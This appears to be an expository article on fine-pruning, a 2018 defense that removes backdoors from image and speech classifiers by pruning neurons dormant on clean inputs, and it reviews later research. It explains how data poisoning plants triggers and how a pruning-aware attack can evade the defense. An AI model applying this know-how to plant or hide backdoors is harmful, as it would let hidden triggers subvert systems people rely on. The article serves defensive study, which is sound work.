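# Fine-pruning: removing backdoors by pruning neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, then fine-tuning

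## Backdoored classifiers and the setting the defense was built for

Fine-pruning is a method for removing a backdoor from a neural network that someone else has trained. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The network handles ordinary inputs correctly but misclassifies inputs that carry a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. To remove the backdoor, the defender deletes the neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate, then briefly trains the remaining network on trigger-free data. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, of New York University, introduced the method in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) and tested it on a face recognizer, a spoken-digit recognizer and a traffic-sign detector, all of which they had backdoored themselves.

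### What a backdoor does

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for instance a photograph to a person's name. The usual example of a backdoored classifier comes from face recognition. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) pasted a particular pair of sunglasses onto face photographs, labelled every altered photograph with the name of one target person, and added them to the training data. The trained network still identified ordinary faces correctly, but it tended to return the target's name for anyone who wore the glasses. In the version of this attack that Liu and colleagues rebuilt in 2018, the network identifies a picture of the actor Mark Wahlberg in the sunglasses as the actress A.J. Cook. When Chen and colleagues tried different pairs of glasses, the network identified none of the faces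 as the target.

The attack relies on ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. If enough examples link one pair of sunglasses to one name, the network learns to treat the sunglasses as decisive. Very few examples can be enough. Chen and colleagues reached a success rate of around 90% with 57 altered photographs in a training set of roughly 600,000. Their results were more uneven when they photographed five friends in real glasses. With real sunglasses, two of the five could impersonate the target every time after 40 poisoned examples, while the others fell short of that even after 200.

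Backdoors belong to a wider family of attacks on training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates attacks that only tamper with the training data from those that also require the attacker to act on the finished model, as a backdoor does when the attacker presents the trigger. An adversarial example is an input subtly altered to fool an honestly trained network. It exploits a flaw that the network already has and the attacker must find, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the flaw and introduces it during training.

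Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because the test sets contain no triggers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They built 90 backdoored networks, one for each way of mislabeling one digit as another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and for some of the 90 it was slightly lower. The networks classified at least 99.9% of images with the bright pixel as the digit the attacker wanted.

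### Neurons, channels and activations

Fine-pruning works on the inside of the network, so a little of the arithmetic is needed. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the layer below produced, multiplies them by a table of weights, adds a list of biases, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ stands for the outputs of layer i, wᵢ for its weights, bᵢ for its biases and φ for the nonlinear function. Each number in aᵢ is the activation of one neuron. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph, is a₀. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The designer chooses the number of layers and of neurons per layer before training, which sets the weights and biases.

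In fine-pruning, the relevant function φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns zero when its input is negative and returns the input unchanged otherwise. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.3, the inputs 2 and 1 give a sum of 1 − 2 + 0.3 = −0.7, so the activation is 0. The inputs 2 and 0 give a sum of 1.3, so the activation is 1.3. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active on an input when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is exactly zero. A neuron may therefore be dormant on every ordinary photograph and active on an unusual one, and fine-pruning relies on the idea that triggers activate such neurons.

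Networks for images start with convolutional layers. Each neuron in such a layer computes its output from only a small patch of the layer below, using a small block of weights called a filter. The same filter applies at every position in the image, and the neurons that share it make up one channel. A channel is in effect a map of where some feature occurs, such as an edge, a patch of colour or, deeper in the network, something more complex. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron depends on every output of the layer below, then turn these features into a class.

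Liu and colleagues follow other work on pruning in using "neuron" loosely. Pruning a neuron in a convolutional layer means removing one whole output channel. The last convolutional layer of their speech network has 256 neurons in this sense.

Gu and colleagues illustrate how a backdoor could work with two networks, one that classifies the input normally and a smaller one that only detects the trigger. A final layer overrides the normal answer whenever the detector fires. An attacker who could change the architecture would build this directly. If the architecture is fixed, the attacker has to fit the detector into the weights of the existing layers, and training on poisoned data is one way to find those weights.

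### The 2018 threat model

A threat model states what the attacker and the defender can each do and know. *Fine-Pruning* takes its threat model, with small changes, from *BadNets*. The model starts from the cost of computing. Training a large network could take weeks on many processors, so people rented machines or had someone else do the training. *BadNets* reports that two days before the 2017 deadline of a leading machine-learning conference, a 16-processor machine on Amazon's cloud was at its maximum price of $144 an hour.

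In this setting, a user has training data and a network design but not the means to train the network. She sends both to an outside company, which returns the trained weights and biases. Because she does not fully trust the company, she withholds a validation set of labelled, trigger-free inputs. She deploys the network only if its accuracy on that set is high enough, for example above a threshold in the service contract.

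The company is the attacker, and it controls almost everything about training. It can add any number of poisoned examples, alter the clean ones, change the length and speed of training, or set the network's weights by hand. It cannot see the validation set. It also cannot change the network's architecture, because the user would notice. To succeed, it must return a network that misbehaves on triggered inputs but still passes the accuracy check.

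This attacker is much stronger than the one in the sunglasses work. Chen and colleagues assumed someone, perhaps an insider on a data-collection team, who can add only a few images and knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data. The speech attack that Liu and colleagues borrowed was designed for an attacker who alters a finished model without access to the training data. Liu and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that a defense is more convincing if it holds against a strong attacker, whereas a paper on attacks should show that even a weak attacker is dangerous. This reasoning is sound, but the three attacks they reproduced only poison the training data, which uses little of the attacker's freedom.

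The defender is the same user, after she receives the trained network. She can run the network, inspect its weights and change them, and she has her clean validation data. She does not know whether the network has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which class it leads to. She can therefore measure clean accuracy but not the attacker's success rate, so any rule for when to stop pruning has to be based on clean accuracy alone. Her remedy also has to take far less computation than training from scratch, or she would have had no reason to outsource the training.

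The defense depends on clean validation data, which is easy to get when the only attacker is the company that did the training. It is harder to get in the case Chen and colleagues considered, where the poison enters during data collection, because a user who splits her validation set off the same collection cannot be sure that it is clean. Gu and colleagues also considered a user who downloads a pretrained network from an online repository and adapts it to a new task. She may have only the public validation set that came with the model.

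Researchers now study outsourced training as one case among several. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists poisoned data, compromised pre-trained encoders (networks that turn images into features for others to build on) and maliciously altered model files as ways to introduce a backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) still includes the 2018 scenario almost unchanged, with a victim who has clean data and a model design but no computing power. For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes a "post-training defense setting" close to that of the 2018 user, in which the defender receives a finished model, has access to its parameters and tries to remove any backdoor without making the model less useful. This variety makes comparisons difficult. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses,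 uses no single threat model in its experiments because each defense it covers makes its own assumptions.

### The three test systems

For the face attack, Liu and colleagues used DeepID, a face-recognition network with three convolutional layers, followed by two parallel branches and two fully connected layers. The images came from YouTube Aligned Faces, a collection of video frames cropped and aligned on the face. They took 100 images of each of 1,283 people and kept a tenth for testing, which left 115,470 for training. They then picked 180 people at random, one in seven, superimposed the sunglasses on their faces and changed their labels to the target person. This is far more poisoned data than the 57 photographs Chen and colleagues used, so a defense that works against this attack has not been tested on a backdoor planted with so few images.

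The speech system recognizes the spoken digits 0 to 9. Its network is AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. AlexNet can process sound because a recording can be drawn as a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time. The trigger is a fixed noise pattern added to the recording. The attacker wants the network to classify each triggered digit as the next one up, so that 3 becomes 4 and 9 becomes 0, rather than assign them all to a single target class. The network must therefore still recognize the true digit to give the attacker's chosen answer. The data set is small, with 3,000 training recordings (300 per digit) and 1,684 test recordings. The attack adds 300 poisoned recordings, about 9% of the enlarged training set.

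For traffic signs the network is Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in a picture and classifies them. One convolutional part extracts features, another proposes regions that may contain a sign, and fully connected layers classify each region as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The trigger is a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Gu and colleagues had already shown that such a trigger can work on a real sign. They stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and one of their backdoored networks labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

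That network was trained to misclassify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Liu and colleagues chose another of Gu's attacks, an untargeted one that succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, because the face and speech attacks were both targeted. They took 6,889 training images from a data set of U.S. traffic signs, made a copy of each with the sticker on it, and gave every copy a random wrong label, so half of the training set was poisoned. They used another 1,724 images for testing.

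Before any defense, the three backdoored networks scored as follows.

| System | Network | Attacker's goal | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | DeepID | one chosen person | 97.8% | 100% |
| Spoken digits | AlexNet | the next digit | 99% | 77% |
| Traffic signs | Faster R-CNN | any wrong class | 85% | 99.2% |

(In their table of results Liu and colleagues give the traffic-sign figures as 84.9% and 99.1%.)

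The face network would pass almost any accuracy check, since Chen and colleagues measured 97.83% for a DeepID trained without a backdoor. The traffic-sign network would be easier to catch. Gu and colleagues measured 90.0% for a Faster R-CNN without a backdoor on the same kind of signs and 86.4% for their own version of the untargeted backdoor, so a user with a good idea of what accuracy to expect might have rejected the network.

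### Two definitions of attack success

The success rates in the table come from two different formulas. For the targeted attacks, on faces and speech, the rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A triggered "3" classified as "7" counts as a failure if the attacker wanted a different class, even though the user still gets a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues had used a stricter rule in their own experiments, counting a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

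An untargeted attack has no wanted class, so Liu and colleagues measure how much accuracy the trigger destroys:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs)

Dividing by clean accuracy keeps the success rate from counting signs that the network would have got wrong without the trigger. With a clean accuracy of 84.9% and a success rate of 99.1%, the accuracy on triggered signs must be 84.9% × (1 − 0.991), or about 0.8%. A network that guessed randomly among the three classes would be right a third of the time, which gives a success rate of about 61%. To be wrong more often than that, a network must still identify the sign's class in at least some cases and then output a different one.

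This measure can be above zero even without a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues tested their honest network on stickered signs, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because a sticker hides part of the sign. The formula turns that drop into a success rate of about 9%. An untargeted rate of 30% therefore means that the trigger lowers the network's accuracy to 30% below its usual level, and the sticker might have caused some of that drop without a backdoor. A targeted rate of 30% means that the network gives 30% of triggered inputs the label the attacker chose.

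## Whether triggers use neurons that clean inputs leave dormant

Fine-pruning can remove a backdoor only if the backdoor depends on neurons that clean inputs barely activate. Liu and colleagues supported this premise with an argument about spare capacity and, more convincingly, with activation measurements on backdoored networks. Later work, which looked for backdoor neurons in other ways, only partly supports the premise.

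### The spare-capacity argument

A network can learn a backdoor and keep its accuracy on clean inputs, so Liu and colleagues infer that it had spare learning capacity. Earlier work on reducing the computation that networks need supports this inference. Engineers had found that they could delete a significant fraction of a trained network's neurons without harming its accuracy, so many networks have more neurons than their task requires.

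The next premise is that the spare capacity lies in neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, and that training puts the backdoor there. This does not follow from spare capacity alone. What a network can learn depends on its weights, and a neuron that responds to clean inputs may be able to respond to a sticker as well. There is still some reason to expect training to favour dormant neurons. Changing a neuron that clean inputs activate also changes the network's answers on those inputs, and training penalises changes that make those answers worse. It does not penalise changes to neurons that clean inputs never activate. The premise is therefore plausible for a network trained on poisoned data in the ordinary way, but only measurement can show whether it is true.

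Pruning is meant to disable the backdoor by deleting the dormant neurons. This works only if the attacker's answer depends on those neurons and the remaining neurons cannot produce it without them. In the speech attack, the attacker's answer depends on the true digit, so the neurons that recognize clean digits must also help produce it. The defender needs to keep those neurons, so pruning has to work by deleting the neurons that detect the noise pattern.

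### Activations in the first backdoored networks

The observation behind the premise comes from *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues first looked at a handwritten-digit network, backdoored to label each digit as the next one. They plotted the 16 filters of its first layer and found some that appeared to do nothing except recognize the trigger, whether it was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of them. They took this as a sign that the deeper layers would represent the trigger in only a few neurons.

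The traffic-sign network had no such filters in its first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. Later layers combine the simple features that earlier ones find, so the network may build its sticker detector over several layers.

BadNets examines the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. It plots each neuron's average activation on clean images, its average on images with the trigger sticker, and the difference. Three groups of neurons fired only when the sticker was present. The activations of the other neurons did not depend on the sticker. This network had the untargeted backdoor that Liu and colleagues later rebuilt.

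A further experiment shows that these neurons help cause the wrong answers. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of the U.S. network and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish traffic signs, as a user adapting a downloaded model might. The same neurons fired on stickered Swedish signs. Gu and colleagues also multiplied the input weights of these neurons by a constant before retraining, to make the neurons fire more strongly. The resulting Swedish networks had the following accuracy.

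| Factor applied to the input weights | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on stickered signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Amplifying these neurons made the sticker more damaging, so they matter to the backdoor. It also reduced clean accuracy by 15.5 percentage points at the largest factor. If the neurons had stayed at zero on every clean sign, amplifying them would not have changed clean accuracy. Either some clean signs activated them from the start, or the larger weights pushed their sums above zero on signs that had not activated them before. In both cases, the separation between clean and backdoor neurons is less complete than it appears in the plots.

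Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on their face and speech networks. For the face network, they plotted average activations in the last convolutional layer on clean faces and on faces with the sunglasses, and described the backdoor neurons as clearly visible in the second plot. They reported the same finding for the speech network but showed no plot. By 2018 the evidence covered a face recognizer, a speech recognizer and a traffic-sign detector. All were convolutional networks with ReLU neurons, and in each case one fixed trigger activated the backdoor.

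The researchers judged these plots of average activations by eye, but neurons with the same average can behave very differently. If one neuron outputs 20 on one clean image in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while another outputs 0.2 on every clean image, both average 0.2. The first may recognize a rare kind of sign, but a ranking by average activation treats the two alike. A low average is also a looser condition than strict dormancy, which requires an output of exactly zero.

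### How a backdoor can do without dormant neurons

Liu and colleagues point out two ways in which a backdoor could work without any dormant neurons. One is to suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on stop signs, the network's score for "stop sign" is twice this output, and its score for "speed limit" is fixed at 4. A clean stop sign then scores 6 against 4, and the network classifies it correctly. If a trigger sticker makes the neuron's sum negative, the ReLU function returns 0, and the network classifies the sign as a speed limit because the scores are now 0 against 4. No neuron fires for the sticker, and the neuron that carries the backdoor is one that clean stop signs activate strongly, so a defender who ranks neurons by clean activation would keep it.

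The other way uses the strength of the activation. A ReLU output has no upper limit, so a neuron can have one meaning at low values and another at high values. Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 3 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones, and the score for the attacker's class is twice the output minus 8. The score is then at most −2 on clean inputs but is 12 on triggered ones. The neuron is again active on clean inputs, so it would survive pruning.

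Liu and colleagues also showed that such backdoors are possible in practice. Their pruning-aware attack trains a network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Ordinary poisoned training tends to produce backdoors that use dormant neurons, but an attacker who knows about the defense can avoid this. Several groups have since gathered evidence on how strong the tendency is when attackers do not try to avoid it, while looking for better ways to find backdoor neurons.

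### Ranking neurons by their response to the trigger

The most direct way to find backdoor neurons is to compare each neuron's activation with and without the trigger. A defender does not have the trigger, so *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) first reconstructs one. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign every image to that class. An unusually small pattern for one class is evidence of a backdoor, and that pattern stands in for the real trigger. The method then ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more active they are on images with this pattern than on clean images.

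They did this on six backdoored networks. In four of them poisoned data had planted the backdoor, as in *BadNets*. The other two used the Trojan attack, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons inside a network and then retrains the network around it. In every case the top 1% of neurons were enough for the attack, which still worked when Wang and colleagues set all the others to zero. The average activations of these top neurons were:

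| Backdoored network | Clean images | Images with the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.19 | 4.74 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 42.86 | 304.05 |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,172.29 |
| PubFig (faces) | 5.38 | 25.88 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2.14 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 1.20 | 13.97 |

The trigger makes these neurons between 4 and 12 times more active, but none of the six clean averages is zero, so some neurons that respond strongly to the trigger are not strictly dormant on clean inputs. The top neurons might still rank near the bottom of their layer on clean images, but the table cannot show this because it covers only the top 1%.

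Finding enough neurons to carry out the attack was easier than finding all the neurons that could support it. On GTSRB, Wang and colleagues had to delete about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to bring the attack success rate to nearly 0%, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. They attribute this to redundancy, meaning that lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor after the top ones are deleted. Pruning worked less well on the YouTube Face network, whose second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, with clean and backdoor neurons "heavily mixed". By the time the attack success rate had fallen to 1.6%, clean accuracy had fallen from 97.55% to 81.4%. Ranking neurons by dormancy would have had the same problem in that layer, because deleting the backdoor neurons also deleted neurons needed to classify clean faces.

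Wang and colleagues got much better results when they pruned the last convolutional layer instead. In all four networks with poisoned-data backdoors, deleting at most 8% of that layer's neurons reduced attack success to below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points. This supports the choice of layer in fine-pruning, but it also shows that dormancy is an imprecise guide to which neurons to delete. In the 2018 experiments, attack success collapsed only after Liu and colleagues had deleted between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. The networks and triggers differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but there is a clear reason for a gap, since many neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, and measurements on clean inputs cannot distinguish these from backdoor neurons.

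Dormancy seems to have failed more seriously on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy dropped rapidly when they applied fine-pruning to the GTSRB network, which suggests that the network needed some of the neurons ranked as least active.

Ranking neurons by their response to a reconstructed trigger depends on the quality of the reconstruction. On a Trojan network, deleting 30% of the neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still succeeded 87.3% of the time. The two triggers excited partly different neurons. Ranking by dormancy avoids this problem because it uses no trigger.

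### The largest activation in the layer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, measured how strongly a whole layer responds. They trained AlexNet on the 43 classes of GTSRB, with a small square as the trigger, and summarized the activations of the 128 neurons in the last convolutional layer with three norms. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute values, the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For activations of 0, 1 and 9, the norms are 10, about 9.06 and 9.

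All three norms reached higher values when the trigger was present, and the ℓ∞ norm increased most, as expected if the trigger strongly activates a few neurons. This result fits the dormancy premise and the activation-strength alternative equally well. The ℓ∞ norm keeps only the largest value in the layer, so it cannot show whether that neuron was silent or moderately active on clean images. Plots of individual neurons did show some that clearly responded to the trigger.

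Xu and colleagues then pruned neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold, which they lowered in steps from about 32.3, the highest activation that clean images produced. At a threshold of 7, attack success had fallen from 81.61% to 48.42%, and clean accuracy from 96.91% to 95.21%. At 6, attack success was still 42.99%, while clean accuracy had dropped to 91.38%. Fine-pruning instead deletes neurons with low activations on clean inputs, so both methods would delete the same neuron only if it had low activations on clean images and high activations on triggered ones. The attack still succeeded nearly half the time, so the backdoor did not depend only on the neurons with the highest activations. Xu and colleagues did not rank the same neurons by dormancy, so their experiment does not show whether the rest of the backdoor was in dormant neurons or in ones that clean images also use.

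### Sensitivity to small changes in the weights

A neuron can be silent on clean inputs and still be close to firing. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, use this closeness to find backdoor neurons without a trigger. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1:

output = φ((1 + δ)·w·a + (1 + ξ)·b)

Here w·a is the weighted sum of the neuron's inputs and b is its bias. The changes δ and ξ can differ between neurons, but none may exceed a fixed limit ε. Within that limit, Wu and Wang choose the changes that make the network perform as badly as possible on clean images.

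The experiment used three ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One had no backdoor, one had a backdoor with a fixed trigger, and one had a backdoor whose trigger varied from image to image. Under the same limit on weight changes, both backdoored networks made more errors than the one without a backdoor. They assigned most of the clean images they misclassified to the attacker's target class, because the small weight changes had partly activated the backdoor even without a trigger.

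Wu and Wang explain this by assuming, citing the 2018 paper, that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs. For example, if a dormant neuron's weighted input is 1.0 and its bias is −1.2, the sum is −0.2 and the ReLU output is 0. Raising the weights by 20% and shrinking the bias by 20% gives 1.2 − 0.96 = 0.24, so the neuron fires on a clean input. If the weighted input and the bias are both negative, no change of less than 100% can make the sum positive unless the neuron's inputs also change. The method therefore tends to find neurons that are nearly active and that influence the output once they fire. Ranking by dormancy would include many of these, along with neurons that are far from firing or have no effect when they do. The experiment is consistent with the assumption but did not test it, because Wu and Wang did not measure how active the sensitive neurons were on clean images.

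One of Wu and Wang's comparisons comes closer to a test. They gave each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and adjusted the masks using a small set of clean images. The first version optimized only for clean accuracy. The second also required the network to stay accurate under worst-case changes to its neurons. In both versions, deleting the roughly 5% of neurons with the smallest masks sharply reduced the attack success rate. Clean accuracy stayed high in the second version but began to fall significantly in the first. Wu and Wang conclude that without the worst-case changes, backdoor neurons remain mixed with neurons that clean classification needs. The first version is more similar to fine-pruning, since both judge a neuron by what it does for clean inputs in the unperturbed network. This criterion does rank backdoor neurons near the bottom, but it ranks useful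 neurons there as well.

Sensitivity is also an imperfect marker, because networks without a backdoor have some sensitive neurons too. With a large budget and a more thorough search for the worst-case changes, the method deleted 296 neurons instead of 233, but left an attack success rate of 31.34% instead of 0.46%. The large budget made too many neurons sensitive for the method to pick out the right ones.

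Many modern networks, including ResNet-18, also contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel to a standard range and then apply a learned scale and shift. In such networks, Wu and Wang perturb the scale and shift, because normalization can cancel changes to the weights. In *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue that the backdoor is hidden in the batch normalization layers and not in the convolutional layers that fine-pruning edits, because they could repair backdoored networks by modifying only the batch normalization parameters. This doesn't settle where the backdoor is. The scale and shift can switch a whole channel on or off, so the repair could succeed even if the convolutional filters had learned to detect the trigger. In that case, the repair would silence the same channels that a defender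 could otherwise prune.

### Weight magnitude and filters that serve both tasks

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measured directly what each filter contributes. They deleted one filter at a time from backdoored ResNet-18 networks and recorded the change in loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

clean loss change = loss on clean inputs without the filter − loss on clean inputs with it

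backdoor loss change = loss on triggered inputs without the filter − loss on triggered inputs with it

The backdoor loss is computed with the attacker's desired answer as the correct one, so a positive change in this loss means the filter was helping the attack. The measurements covered shallow and deep layers in networks with backdoors from six different attacks.

Some filters had positive values on both measures, so they served both clean classification and the backdoor. Li, Jiang and Yi call these hybrid filters and sort all filters into four kinds. The last column of this table adds how ranking by dormancy would affect each kind, deduced from the definitions rather than tested in an experiment.

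| Kind of filter | Clean loss after deletion | Backdoor loss after deletion | Under a dormancy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | rises | hardly changes | mostly kept |
| Backdoor | hardly changes | rises | deleted if clean inputs barely activate it |
| Hybrid | rises | rises | mostly kept, with its share of the backdoor |
| Redundant | hardly changes | hardly changes | deleted if clean inputs barely activate it |

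The last column relies on the fact that deleting a filter that outputs zero on every clean input leaves the clean loss unchanged. A filter whose deletion raises the clean loss must therefore be active on at least some clean inputs. But a filter can be active on clean inputs and still have a clean loss change near zero, because other filters duplicate what it does. Pruning the most dormant filters would also leave a backdoor filter of this kind in place.

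Li and colleagues propose the size of a filter's weights as a better guide. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that contribute little, so larger filters tend to be more important in a clean network. Most backdoor filters, however, had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to clean accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this to additional weights for recognizing the trigger. The difference was consistent enough to identify backdoored networks with 98% accuracy across six attacks. But two more advanced attacks, DFST and LIRA, can produce backdoor filters with small weights that are hard to distinguish from redundant ones.

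Weight magnitude and dormancy are different criteria. A filter with large weights may still output zero on clean inputs if its bias or the signs of its weights keep the sum negative, and both criteria would then flag it. A hybrid filter may also have large weights, but clean inputs activate it, so only the magnitude criterion would flag it. The 2024 experiment compared weights with loss changes and did not record activations, so it does not show how many backdoor filters were dormant.

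Deleting one filter at a time may also understate how widely a backdoor spreads. Wang and colleagues had found that other neurons could sustain the attack after the most responsive ones were removed, and deleting a filter with such substitutes would change the backdoor loss little. This does not cast doubt on the existence of hybrid filters, which showed an effect even when deleted alone. Deleting a hybrid filter reduces clean accuracy and keeping it leaves part of the backdoor in place, so pruning whole channels could not fully separate clean behaviour from the backdoor in these networks.

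## How dormant neurons are ranked and pruned

Liu and colleagues turn the dormancy premise into a procedure that deletes neurons one at a time, beginning with the least active, until clean accuracy suffers. They call this stage the pruning defense. It works as follows:

1. Run every clean validation input through the network and record the outputs of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Average the outputs of each neuron.
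3. Sort the neurons from the lowest average to the highest.
4. Remove the neuron with the lowest average among those that remain.
5. Measure the accuracy of the smaller network on the validation data.
6. If the accuracy is still above a minimum chosen in advance, return to step 4. Otherwise stop.

The defender can rank the neurons without labels for her inputs, and needs labels only to measure accuracy. She ranks the neurons only once, because removing one does not change the outputs of the others in its layer, which take input only from the previous layer. If she pruned several layers, the ranking could become outdated, since removing a neuron from an earlier layer changes the inputs to later ones.

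### Averaging over inputs and positions

For each input, a channel produces a whole grid of outputs, one for each position in the image, so there is more than one way to average them. The 2018 paper says only "average activation". Its code does not help either, according to TrojanZoo's *attack_agnostic*, a documentation page for a software library of backdoor attacks and defenses, which notes that the details of the pruning are not open. Implementations usually average over positions as well as inputs:

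sₖ = (1 / (N × H × W)) × Σₙ Σₕ Σ_w aₖ(n, h, w)

Here sₖ is the score of channel k, N is the number of clean inputs, and H and W are the height and width of the grid. The term aₖ(n, h, w) is the channel's output for input n at row h and column w. For example, with two inputs and a 2 × 2 grid, a channel that outputs 0, 0, 0 and 4 on one input and 0 everywhere on the other has a score of 4 / 8 = 0.5.

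*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on pretrained image encoders, uses this average to test the attack against fine-pruning, but takes the absolute value of each output first. This makes no difference after a ReLU, which never returns a negative number. Before the ReLU, it can make a large difference, because a channel that outputs −5 at every position would count as highly active even though the ReLU would turn all its outputs into 0.

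Averaging over positions also lowers the scores of channels that respond to small details. On a grid of six rows and six columns, a channel that outputs 9 at one position and 0 elsewhere scores 0.25, while a channel that outputs 0.5 everywhere scores 0.5. Ranking by highest output would reverse their order. Under averaging, a useful channel that detects a small feature of a traffic sign could therefore rank among the dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues did not compare ways of averaging.

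*Poison-then-Hide* prunes a channel by setting its weights and bias to zero and multiplying its output by a fixed gate of zero. This has the same effect on the next layer as removing the channel. The gate keeps the channel's output at zero even if later training moves its weights away from zero.

### The three phases in a worked example

In this invented example, a network has ten equally common classes and eight channels, A to H, in its last convolutional layer. Its clean accuracy is 96% and the attack success rate is 99%. The table lists the channels in the order the defender removes them. She can see the clean averages and the clean accuracy, but not the two columns that involve the trigger.

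| Channel removed | Average on clean inputs | Average on triggered inputs | Clean accuracy after removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 96.0% | 99% |
| F | 0.01 | 0.01 | 96.0% | 99% |
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 96.0% | 99% |
| E | 0.03 | 4.10 | 96.0% | 58% |
| H | 0.05 | 3.60 | 95.8% | 1% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 91.0% | 1% |
| D | 1.70 | 1.60 | 64.0% | 4% |
| G | 2.40 | 2.30 | 10.0% | 0% |

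Neither clean inputs nor inputs with the trigger activate neurons C, F and A, so deleting them changes nothing. E and H respond almost only to the trigger, and deleting them disables the backdoor and lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The network uses B, D and G to classify clean inputs, so accuracy falls as soon as the defender starts deleting them. Once all eight are gone, the network assigns every input to the same class, which is correct one time in ten.

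Liu and colleagues saw roughly these three phases in the curves for all three of their networks. But the defender sees a flat accuracy curve throughout the first five removals, which doesn't show when the backdoor starts to fail or when it is gone.

If the minimum accuracy is 92%, she stops after removing B, because that lowers clean accuracy to 91%. The 2018 paper does not say whether she should then restore B. In this example she should, because the network with only C, F, A, E and H removed has the same attack success rate and nearly five points more clean accuracy.

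### Why only the last convolutional layer

Liu and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer of each network, which is the third in the DeepID face recognizer and the fifth in both the AlexNet speech recognizer and the Faster R-CNN traffic-sign detector. They chose this layer because later convolutional layers encode the features from earlier layers sparsely, meaning that a given input activates few of the channels, so pruning a later layer has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. Sparse layers also suit a ranking by dormancy, whereas a channel that detects edges responds to nearly every image, with or without a trigger, so its average activation is little help in finding the backdoor.

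The position of the pruned layer also matters. In AlexNet, all information about the input reaches the fully connected layers through the last convolutional layer, so if the defender removes the channels there that signal the trigger, the signal has no other path forward. In DeepID, both parallel branches read from the third convolutional layer, so pruning it affects both.

An experiment by Wu and Wang shows how much the choice of layer can matter, although they ranked neurons by sensitivity to weight changes, not by dormancy. Their network for handwritten digits had two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and an output layer. Deleting two neurons in the second convolutional layer cut attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%.

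This is a very small network, and the 2018 networks were shallow by later standards. In deeper networks it is less obvious which layers to prune, and some have no convolutional layers. *Poison-then-Hide* prunes the convolutional layers in the last two of the network's numbered groups of layers. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) tests fine-pruning against its attack on Vision Transformers, image classifiers built from transformer blocks, by ranking neurons from the fully connected parts of all 12 blocks in a single list. Activations in different layers may be on different scales, so a block whose outputs are generally small could lose neurons it needs before another block loses neurons it does not use.

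### What pruning costs

According to Liu and colleagues, pruning takes one forward pass per validation input, which means running the network once on each input without adjusting any weights. The defender must be able to run the network anyway, since she intends to use it. Training takes far more computation because it requires many forward passes, a backward pass for each, and a calculation of how to change every weight.

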